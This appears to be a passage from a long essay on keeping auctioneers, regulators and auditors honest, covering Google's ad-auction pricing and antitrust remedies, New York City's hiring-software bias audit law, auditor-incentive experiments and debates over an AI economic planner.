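Cryptography can stop an auctioneer from inventing a bid after seeing the real ones. Each bidder sends a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the auctioneer cannot open. The bidders open their envelopes only after the auctioneer has sent everyone copies of all of them. An auctioneer could still plant several fake bidders in advance and refuse to open the fake bids that turn out too high, so every bidder also puts down a deposit and loses it if they don't open their envelope.

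*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes two designs of this kind. The first needs only two rounds and is credible and strategy-proof, but its credibility depends, very roughly, on extremely high bids being rare. The second works without that condition, though it may take many more messages. The paper itself studies what is possible when every bidder can post messages that all the others see.

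Commitments would only partly solve the problem in search advertising, because they would fix the bids but Google would still control the click predictions. Google could also commit to its predictions and let an auditor open a sample later. This would show that Google had used the predictions it committed to, but not that it had made them honestly.

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if only the seller knows what the item costs to provide, even the best first-price auction stops being credible, while an ascending auction can still work. Search ads have a hidden cost of this sort, since an irrelevant ad annoys users and only Google estimates by how much. The paper also considers secret deals between the seller and one bidder. An ascending auction with a suitable minimum price leaves no deal that benefits both of them, but a first-price auction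 may leave one even when the seller makes public announcements.

The other paper, *Very Credible Auction* (2026), questions the assumption that bidders can commit never to pay more than they bid. If they can't, a seller's promise not to accept more is also hard to believe, and the paper concludes that a first-price auction can be credible without being "very credible".

### The changes Google made to search prices

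In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with the results. It had done this through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Mehta also examined Google's ad prices, which its staff could raise through several adjustments they called pricing knobs.

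| Adjustment | What Google did | Why advertisers paid more |
|---|---|---|
| Squashing | Narrowed the gap between the click predictions of the winner and the runner-up | The runner-up's score sets the winner's price |
| Format pricing | Charged more for ads shown with extras, such as additional links | Winners paid for the larger format |
| Randomised second-price auction | Sometimes swapped the top two ads when their scores were close | Advertisers had to bid well above a rival to be sure of the better place |

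Squashing has a simple textbook form, which is probably not exactly Google's. In the example, the shoe shop's price is

12 × (0.03 ÷ 0.05)^k

When k is 1, the predictions count in full and the price is $7.20. Lowering k to 0.5 raises the price to about $9.30. Below about 0.36, the price would exceed the shop's $10 bid, so the department store would win instead. Between about 0.36 and 1, lowering k increases what Google collects without changing the ad the person searching sees.

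Jerry Dischler, then Google's head of advertising products, testified in 2023 that changes to the auctions had raised prices by about 5% for the typical advertiser and perhaps 10% for some searches. He also said that Google tended not to tell advertisers about such changes. Mehta's ruling describes experiments in which price increases of 5% to 15% still made money after advertisers had cut back. Mehta also found that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal auction fluctuations.

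Google said advertisers were paying more because its ads had become more valuable. This is partly true. A larger ad with extra links attracts more clicks, so a seller can reasonably charge more for it, and better predictions bring advertisers customers who are more likely to buy. But higher quality does not explain squashing well, because squashing reduces the advantage an advertiser gets from having an ad that people want to click. It also does not explain the secrecy well, since a company that has improved its product usually wants customers to know. In emails from 2019 shown at the trial, Dischler and colleagues discussed how to make up a shortfall against a revenue target, which is more direct evidence of a profit motive than the price increases themselves.

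Google changed a formula that it had never fully published, whereas Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer breaks an announced rule. Mehta did not find that Google had invented bids. The difference does not help advertisers, because a rival's higher bid could still have explained every price increase.

### Display ads and rules written by one side

Google also sells banner ads on other companies' websites. Publishers, such as newspapers, manage their ad space with a program called an ad server, which offers the space to exchanges that hold auctions among advertisers. Google owns the leading ad server (DFP), a major exchange (AdX) and the tools that many advertisers use to bid. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and exchanges and had unlawfully tied the two products together. She rejected the claim that it had also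 monopolised a market for advertisers' tools.

Several of Google's policies controlled the order and terms of the bidding. "First Look" let AdX buy space before rival exchanges could compete for it. "Last Look" let AdX see the best rival offer before bidding. If a rival exchange offered $5 and an advertiser on AdX was willing to pay $8, the advertiser could win by paying a cent over $5. In a sealed auction, it might have offered $6 or $7 to be safe. One way publishers had protected themselves was by setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its rivals, but "Unified Pricing Rules" later prohibited this. AdX also kept its fee at about 20% of each sale for years, which Brinkema treated as evidence of monopoly power.

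Google could have publicly explained all of these policies and still profited from them. A credible auction protects bidders from an operator that breaks the rules, but not from one that has written the rules in its own favour.

A separate lawsuit led by Texas alleged something closer to the textbook deception. The states said that Google, under a secret programme called Project Bernanke, sometimes removed the second-highest bid before setting the publisher's price but still charged the advertiser as if that bid had counted. With bids of 10 and 6 and a next-best offer of 4, the advertiser would pay 6 and the publisher would receive a payment based on 4. They said Google pooled the difference and used it to help its advertisers win other auctions. Google disputed the accusations of wrongdoing.

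### Remedies and appeals in December 2026

Mehta declined to break up Google. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which he issued that September, requires Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, so that it cannot raise prices by secretly fine-tuning them. He refused to make Google give advertisers more detailed data on individual searches or restore an option to bid only on an exact phrase. A second *Memorandum Opinion* that December settled the terms of the judgment.

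The duty to disclose covers only "material" changes, and a single 2% price increase might seem too small to announce, although seven of them together are not. The duty would work better if someone outside Google added up the effects of successive changes. Advertisers also learn only that a rule has changed, and without data on individual searches they will struggle to work out how much more they are paying as a result.

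Both sides have appealed the search judgment. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict reversed, arguing that it won its position through competition on the merits. In October the two sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in Mehta's court over how to carry out the remedies, and Google says the government wants measures that go beyond the judge's order.

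Brinkema also refused a breakup when she ruled on remedies in the display case in September 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google agreed during the proceedings to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work and promised that AdWords, its tool for advertisers, would not discriminate in its bidding. The court ordered Google to connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source system that lets publishers take bids from many exchanges at once. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the court refused to make Google publish the source code of DFP's auction logic. Outsiders will therefore have Google's description of its auctions but won't be able to run the code.

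Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, doubts that this will be enough. The plaintiffs had shown that Google tended to invent a new tactic whenever it dropped an unpopular one, and that it had violated remedies that foreign authorities ordered. The order lasts six years, although the plaintiffs wanted fifteen, and it leaves out DV360, the bidding tool that big advertisers use. Brinkema was reluctant to disrupt the market and thought AI might unsettle it anyway. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance. Google has appealed.

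### When customers can leave

A hidden price increase loses Google money only if enough customers respond to it. If an extra click costs Google nothing to supply and the price rises by a fraction p, Google loses money once the number of clicks it sells falls by more than the fraction p ÷ (1 + p).

| Price increase | Fall in clicks that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 15% | 13.0% |
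| 50% (charging 9 when the price should be 6) | 33.3% |

Advertisers can act as a check on Google without catching it adjusting a formula. A shop that tracks its ad spending per pair of shoes sold will notice if the figure rises, whatever the cause, and can move its money elsewhere if it gets a better return there. The check therefore depends less on transparency than on advertisers having a comparable alternative.

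Search advertisers had no good alternative to Google. Google handled almost 90% of US searches and Microsoft's Bing about 6%. A shop that got 1,000 clicks a month from Google could expect fewer than 70 from Bing on the same terms, and if it left Google, a rival would pick up the customers it gave up. Many advertisers also regarded social media ads as a poor substitute, because people there are not searching for products. In the US antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found that the company did not consider its competitors' prices when setting its own.

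Google's users had no reason to leave either, because they paid nothing for a search and never saw what advertisers paid for a click. Shops that pass on their advertising costs may charge them slightly more, but they are unlikely to trace the increase to Google. Google could therefore overcharge advertisers without driving away the users who kept the advertisers there. Its contracts with phone and browser makers made those users even less likely to switch.

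The display market offers some evidence that competition can restrain auction operators. After complaints in 2017 about hidden minimum prices, many exchanges moved to first-price auctions, and AdX did the same in 2019. Akbarpour and Li's theory would suggest this change when customers of a sealed auction stop trusting its operator.

But the change also has an explanation that involves no dishonesty. Systems such as Prebid let publishers compare offers from several exchanges. Suppose one exchange has bids of 10 and 6 and runs a second-price auction, so it offers the publisher 6. Another has bids of 7 and 5 and runs a first-price auction, so it offers 7 and wins, even though the highest bid was on the first exchange. Second-price exchanges therefore had to switch to first-price auctions to keep winning sales. Under either explanation, the pressure came from publishers, who could choose between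 exchanges every time a page loaded.

Google could still weaken competitive pressure because it also ran the ad server in which publishers compared offers. It introduced its Unified Pricing Rules in the same year as its first-price auction. The order to connect with Prebid is meant to make it easier for publishers to leave, but Montoya reports that Brinkema rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation. A publisher that fears losing Google's advertisers may stay even when a rival offers better terms.

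Competition disciplines a firm when customers can compare the overall result and switch easily, and when the people whose attention or money the firm needs will move with them. A company without such rivals is in much the same position as Michigan's unemployment agency, and has an even clearer reason to overcharge. In both cases the effective pressure came slowly, through the courts. The government sued Google over search in 2020, and the appeal is still pending.

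Firms do differ from agencies in who pays for their mistakes. Taxpayers funded the compensation in Michigan and Australia, whereas Google would pay any damages out of its own profits. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers are suing Google in a New York federal court over display advertising. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Google wants that trial paused while it appeals Brinkema's decision, and that the publishers have asked the judge to refuse.

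## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers in the city that use certain hiring software to commission a yearly bias audit of it and post the results online. No government had previously required such audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The city council wanted job applicants to get this kind of information routinely, whereas Google's advertisers learned how its software treated them only because governments sued the company.

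Few employers have published audit results. The law's wording is vague, applicants hardly ever complain, and the department that enforces it knew little about software. Public choice theorists would suspect that employers had captured the law's drafters or the department, but these problems could explain the lack of published results without capture.

### Fifty employers and a million applicants

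The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and get it written to suit them. Sam Peltzman turned the argument into a formal model in 1976. Both relied on differences in how much each person has at stake in a regulation.

Suppose a city council can define hiring software broadly or narrowly in its audit law. The narrow definition saves 50 large employers $200,000 a year each in audit fees and legal risk, or $10 million in total. It costs a million job applicants $20 each on average, or $20 million, because biased software keeps rejecting some of them, so the city as a whole is worse off. But an employer with $200,000 at stake will send a lawyer to every hearing, and hardly any applicant will give up an afternoon for $20.

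The $20 is an average. Someone who misses a good job because of a biased score loses far more but, unlike the home care clients in Arkansas, rarely finds out.

In Peltzman's model, a politician who wants votes gives neither side everything. Suppose exempting a share x of hiring tools wins the politician 12,000x votes through employers' donations and loses 10,000x² votes. The loss accelerates because nobody notices the first exemptions but newspapers report the later ones. The politician does best by exempting 60% of tools, for a net gain of 3,600 votes, compared with 2,000 for exempting all of them. If applicants' groups became twice as effective, the loss would be 20,000x² and the politician would exempt 30%. The model therefore predicts diluted laws more often than abandoned ones. Honest compromise also produces diluted laws, so a diluted law doesn't by itself confirm the model.

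### Paying an overseer to speak up

In a 1991 article, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole examined the overseer's incentives in regulatory capture. In their model, a legislature employs an agency to watch a firm, and the agency sometimes finds evidence that the firm's costs are low. The legislature would use that evidence to pay the firm less. The agency can't forge evidence but can suppress it, so the firm has a reason to pay the agency to keep quiet.

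The same reasoning applies to an inspector who finds a biased hiring tool. Suppose the inspector's silence is worth $100,000 to the employer. Favours have to be discreet, such as a job offer in two years, and lose some value as a result, so the employer can give the inspector at most $80,000 worth. A self-interested inspector will report the tool only for a reward of at least $80,000. If one inspection in four finds a biased tool, the rewards cost the city an average of $20,000 per inspection.

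Laffont and Tirole showed that it can be cheaper to reduce what the firm gains from silence. If the city could cut that gain to $40,000, the necessary reward would fall to $32,000, or $8,000 per inspection.

Rewarding the inspector for findings is safe only because the inspector cannot invent evidence. Paying for findings works badly when nobody checks them, as happened with Michigan's fraud penalties.

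### What employers have to do

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the department's interpretation of that phrase. A tool counts only if the employer does at least one of these things:

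1. relies on its score or ranking alone;
2. gives the score more weight than any other criterion;
3. uses the score to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached.

An employer with such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

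The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity. If it passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, doesn't require employers to do anything about a disparity beyond publishing the audit result.

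### How the bill narrowed

Council member Laurie Cumbo introduced the bill in February 2020. That version put the main duty on software vendors. According to *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools* (Maurer, 2020), they would have had to supply a bias audit before each sale and offer further audits afterwards. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the original proposal also covered most hiring tools, not just those that substantially assist or replace human decisions.

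In a joint letter to Cumbo, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Sale of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2020), civil rights and labour groups asked the council to make employers and vendors correct disparities as well as measure them. By April 2021 a coalition had given up on the audit and asked for a complete moratorium on the tools in a second letter, *The Need For A Moratorium* (2021).

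Recruiting News Network wrote that the council instead weakened the bill's enforcement and reporting provisions in the year after a November 2020 hearing. Alexandra Givens, who led the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2021) that the late changes had left employers with little more than their existing duties under civil rights law. She also objected that the audits ignored age and disability and could give vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products. The council passed the bill 38 to 4 in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature, according to Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring*.

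The department then had to write the detailed rules. It published a first draft in September 2022 and a second in December, held a public hearing after each, and twice delayed the start date. VICE's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms* describes advocates' fears that business interests would use this process to weaken the law further.

This history resembles Peltzman's prediction quite closely. Employers got a narrower law, and applicants' groups got neither a duty to fix disparities nor a moratorium. Firms lobbied and the bill became weaker, but to show that the lobbying caused the change, one would need to match particular requests to particular amendments.

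Some of the changes also have other explanations. New York can regulate employers within its borders much more easily than software companies elsewhere, which is a good reason to move the duty from vendors to employers. Limiting the law to tools that strongly influence decisions spares small firms from auditing every spreadsheet. At least one change to the final rule, a wider definition of machine learning, went against employers.

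The three-part test probably weakened the law the most, regardless of who wanted it. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. An employer that calls the score one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply, and outsiders have no way to check.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, tested the law from an applicant's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched employers' websites and the employers' pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

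| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not give a compliance rate, because an employer with no audit online might use no hiring software, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool falls outside it, or might have hidden a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which might reduce bias or might return the decision to biased managers.

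By November 2024 more audits were public, though still not many. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the public audits they knew of, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

The published results looked suspiciously good. In the Cornell study, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, employees of auditing firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

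An employer with a poor result has a strong reason to hide its audit. Suppose posting a ratio of 0.7 raises the chance of a $2 million discrimination suit by five percentage points, an expected cost of $100,000. One violation at the highest daily fine costs $547,500 a year, so hiding the audit is cheaper unless the employer thinks it has more than an 18% chance of paying that maximum. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 gains much less by hiding its audit, so the audits posted online will tend to be the favourable ones even if every auditor is honest.

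Auditors could also be shading their results. If they nudge ratios over the 0.8 threshold, an unusual number should fall just above it, similar to the bunching of scores in Colombia's census of the poor. If employers are instead withholding bad audits, ratios below 0.8 should be missing, with no pile-up just above it.

### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

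The comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring software, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. Misdirected calls explain only part of why the department received so few complaints. If the helpline had lost three complaints for each one that got through, New Yorkers would still have made only about eight. The more important reason is presumably that applicants do not know when software has scored them.

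The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the posting of results. The department had chosen the companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so its review could not have found employers that broke the law by publishing none.

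*Null Compliance*, the Cornell study, treats enforcement as dependent on complaints because the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations itself and rarely did. The review of 32 companies shows that the department could at least read websites without waiting for a complaint. It does not show that the department could demand an employer's internal records, which it needs to tell whether an employer has wrongly exempted itself.

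### Capture or an unwanted duty

In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of the department, told the council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said the previous mayor's administration had provided no new resources for the law, which the council had passed in that administration's final weeks. Neither explanation involves employers' influence. She described roundtables with auditors, business groups and civil rights advocates, so employers were not the only ones with access.

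Lack of money does not fully explain the department's limited enforcement. The comptroller found that the department made little use of its formal enforcement workbook or of the help it could request from the city's technology office. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but an agency that waits for complaints would have little such evidence.

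The weak enforcement could come from captured officials or from officials protecting their own time. Niskanen's budget-seeking official has no reason to work hard on a duty that brings in no money, especially one that could expose the department's ignorance of a technical subject. The comptroller criticised procedures and did not accuse staff of helping firms, so neglect seems the better explanation. Capture more plausibly explains the drafting, which organised businesses had both a motive and an opportunity to influence.

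Events in 2026 offer a partial test. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes the department's new Research and Analytics Division and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine emphasises enforcing existing laws in his approach to AI.

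The employers and the text of the law have stayed the same. If enforcement rises sharply under Levine, weak capacity and low priority were probably the main problems. If the department investigates seriously and finds that most employers can legally exempt themselves, the problem is the law's definition.

Council member Julie Won introduced a bill in May to create an office for AI oversight within the department. The office would take complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties. It would mainly help people who already suspect that software rejected them.

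Other states have not copied the audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that requires detailed notices to applicants but no bias audit. Employers there can still benefit from testing their software, because courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when judging discrimination claims. In New York, employers publish figures that plaintiffs can use and get no protection in return.

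### Changing who pays the auditor

New York's auditors must have no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit, but the employer chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan showed how much this arrangement can matter in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

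Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, selected at random, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

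Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the engineers' checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

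Because the researchers introduced several changes at once, their results cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat measurements. The main lesson for New York is that honest auditing did not require more virtuous auditors, since some of the same firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer.

New York could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fee on employers and have a second auditor repeat a sample of the calculations. Checking an audit would be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could put a probe in a chimney. A hiring audit uses applicant records that the employer or vendor controls, and the auditor often cannot see the model or its training data. Without the original records, the second auditor could check only the arithmetic.

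Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it. The plants cleaned up because accurate reports could lead to penalties. Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias, so an honest audit might lead only to an embarrassing figure on a website, or to no published figure if the employer withholds it. Sending every audit directly to the city, as Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator, would at least stop employers from choosing which ones to reveal.

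### More audits or more eyes

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested how much the chance of an audit matters in just over 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for randomly selected villages to learn, before building started, that auditors would certainly come. In other villages, he tried to strengthen local scrutiny by inviting more residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some cases by giving out anonymous comment forms.

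Engineers measured theft by digging into the finished roads, estimating what the materials and labour should have cost, and comparing this with what the village claimed to have spent. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% cut the missing share of spending, which had been a little over a quarter, by eight percentage points. Inviting more residents had little effect on average. Village officials responded to the audits by giving more of the project jobs to their relatives, which an auditor checking receipts would be unlikely to stop.

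Local Law 144 works more like the residents' meetings, because it relies on applicants to find an audit, understand it, and complain or apply elsewhere. The students in the Cornell study struggled even to find the audits. An applicant who complains also bears the whole burden of doing so, while most of the benefit goes to later applicants. Guaranteed visits from official auditors would probably do more than better web pages for posting the audits.

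More inspections alone may not be enough, however. Duflo and her colleagues published a second Gujarat experiment in 2018, in which the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff already had a good idea of which plants were the worst, and inspections they chose themselves reduced pollution about three times as much as random ones. New York's department has no such knowledge of hiring software, so random inspections would be more useful there, partly because the department would learn from them.

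### Certifiers that compete for customers

Public choice theorists argue that creating a stronger regulator, in response to a city department's possible neglect of a modest audit law, would give the firms it oversees more to gain from influencing it. A single agency that decides which AI systems may operate can protect established companies from new rivals, and those companies will send it the most lawyers, data and former employees. Neglect and capture call for different remedies, because extra money and staff help an agency that is merely neglectful but make a captured one more useful to the companies that influence it.

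Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues against a central AI regulator on practical and political-economy grounds. It proposes instead that the government authorise several private bodies to certify companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. Developers could choose whether to join a body and which one. Those that met their chosen body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their systems. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so one body's bad approach would not bind the whole industry.

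The usual objection is that a certifier's customers are the firms it judges, and many of them would prefer a lenient judge. Good evidence for this comes from vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages do the testing. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state fixed the price of a test, which probably made leniency more attractive because garages could not easily compete by charging less.

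Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the government could withdraw a certifier's authorisation. How well that threat works depends on how often the government detects leniency. Suppose leniency brings a certifier two extra clients, worth $2 million a year in profit, and its authorisation is worth $20 million. The threat deters leniency only if the yearly chance of losing the authorisation is above 10%. In the audits it reviewed, New York's department found one of at least 17 potential problems, or about 6%, and an overseer that detected leniency no more often than that would not deter the certifier.

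Private certification therefore still needs a capable public overseer, though that overseer has fewer organisations to monitor. Local Law 144 is a rough version of this idea, since private auditors compete for employers' business and a public agency checks their work. The law does not officially authorise auditors or offer a legal reward for taking part, both of which Ball wants. He suggests that a similar scheme could cover algorithmic bias if it also protected participants from liability under civil rights law.

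That reward would give employers much less reason to hide a poor audit, because it would protect them from lawsuits. Laffont and Tirole's remedy likewise reduces the benefit of staying silent. But if protection depended on passing the audit, a favourable result would become far more valuable, and employers would have more reason to look for an auditor willing to provide one.

The Gujarat design offers a way round this. If the government assigned developers to certifiers at random, certifiers could not attract customers by being lenient. But random assignment would also remove the competition between methods that Ball wants. As a compromise, developers could choose their certifier while an independent team, paid by someone else, repeated a random sample of the certifier's checks and published the differences.

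Established audit firms may take over the work before governments settle such questions. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, studied the British and European laws that require online platforms to assess their risks. These laws give companies wide freedom to choose their methods. The researchers expect traditional auditors to bring their own standard procedures, subcontractors and tight timetables, and warn that this could dilute more ambitious ways of examining algorithms. The European law also requires the largest platforms to pay for their own yearly independent audits, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

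## Proposals for an AI economic planner

Most of the checks that worked in the earlier cases came from outside the system, from a court, a journalist with leaked code or a customer who could leave. A planner for a whole economy would have no competitors, and might control the budgets of its own auditors and judges. Some economists and technologists still expect AI to make this kind of planning practical. Nobody has run an economy this way, so the evidence comes from theory, simulations and the behaviour of large firms.

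### Planning by computer

The idea of an economic planner is older than AI. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist economy could not work out the most efficient way to make things. According to Boettke, Candela and Truitt's *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could cut the price of goods that piled up in its warehouses and raise the price of goods that ran out. By 1967 Lange thought a computer could solve the equations for the whole economy in less than a second.

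Early government attempts at computer-aided economic planning made little progress. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, the Soviet authorities balked at the cost of a national planning network that Victor Glushkov proposed in 1962, and the 1973 coup ended a Chilean attempt that relied on telex machines. Enthusiasm has since returned. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes Alibaba founder Jack Ma predicting that data and AI will "allow us to finally achieve a planned economy". Ma distinguished this from Soviet planning but did not say in those remarks who would do the planning.

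*Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) describes the most detailed proposals. They use linear programming, a method Leonid Kantorovich applied to Soviet planning. Planners list the goods they want, the labour and materials available, and the known ways of making each good, and the program finds the most efficient combination. It also produces a shadow price for each scarce input, which is how much more the plan could achieve with one extra unit. If another tonne of steel would let the economy make goods worth 300 more, steel has a shadow price of 300, and a factory that can get only 200 of value from a tonne should use something else.

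The computer scientist Paul Cockshott projected in 2019 that a supercomputer could produce a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes, although researchers had tested such methods only on small model economies. Planners would find out what people want by giving them tokens to spend and adjusting each good's price until sales matched supply. If apples sold for 5 tokens and cost the equivalent of 3 to produce, the next plan would include more apples. Machine learning could help forecast changes in demand.

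Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, make a more cautious case about who should control a business. Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. But headquarters can keep track of only K outlets, and managers could achieve a share α of that value alone, before any gain from coordination. Central control is certain to be better when

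λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow 50 of them needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 2.4. If AI lets it follow all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. AI also helps by turning what a manager knows about local customers into data that headquarters can use.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find some support in retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough and give away samples. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Large retailers may have grown for other reasons, though, and they still buy and sell in markets. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside a firm works only because the firm can see outside prices, which a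 planner of the whole economy would not have.

### The knowledge objection

Mises argued that unless private owners buy and sell land and machinery, these things have no market prices, and nobody can tell whether one way of using them costs more than another. Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that no planner could collect all the relevant knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it concerns particular places and moments. Market prices reflect that knowledge, so when tin becomes scarce its price rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to know why.

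Boettke and Candela (2023) apply this argument to AI in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*. They maintain that more computing power cannot replace competition, because people discover what is worth producing only by competing to sell it. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so earlier data could not have revealed the demand.

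Dapprich and Greenwood reply that linear programming can start from a long list of feasible production methods and pick the economical ones, the kind of sorting that Boettke and Candela say requires a market. Engineers could also consult shadow prices when developing new methods. Markets don't consider every imaginable product either, because the number of entrepreneurs is limited. This is a good answer for existing goods but a weaker one for new goods. An engineer can learn from a shadow price that steel is scarce, but the price gives no one a reason to take a risk on an untested idea.

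AI might make up some of that difference by experimenting. An AI system that ran a business could learn from its failures as an entrepreneur does, and apply the lesson to every other business it ran. But if thousands of AI-run businesses competed, the result would be a market. The knowledge objection therefore applies to a single planner, and gives little reason not to use AI to make economic decisions.

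An AI planner would also have to end failed experiments. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, report that about 40% of new consumer products fail and that only half of the US firms founded in 2012 survived five years. They think markets have outperformed planning because losses quickly force failures to close. An AI planner could probably spot a failing project just as fast, but someone would have to be willing to close it. The Australian officials who ran Robodebt kept using their method for years despite plenty of evidence that it was wrong.

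### The incentive objection

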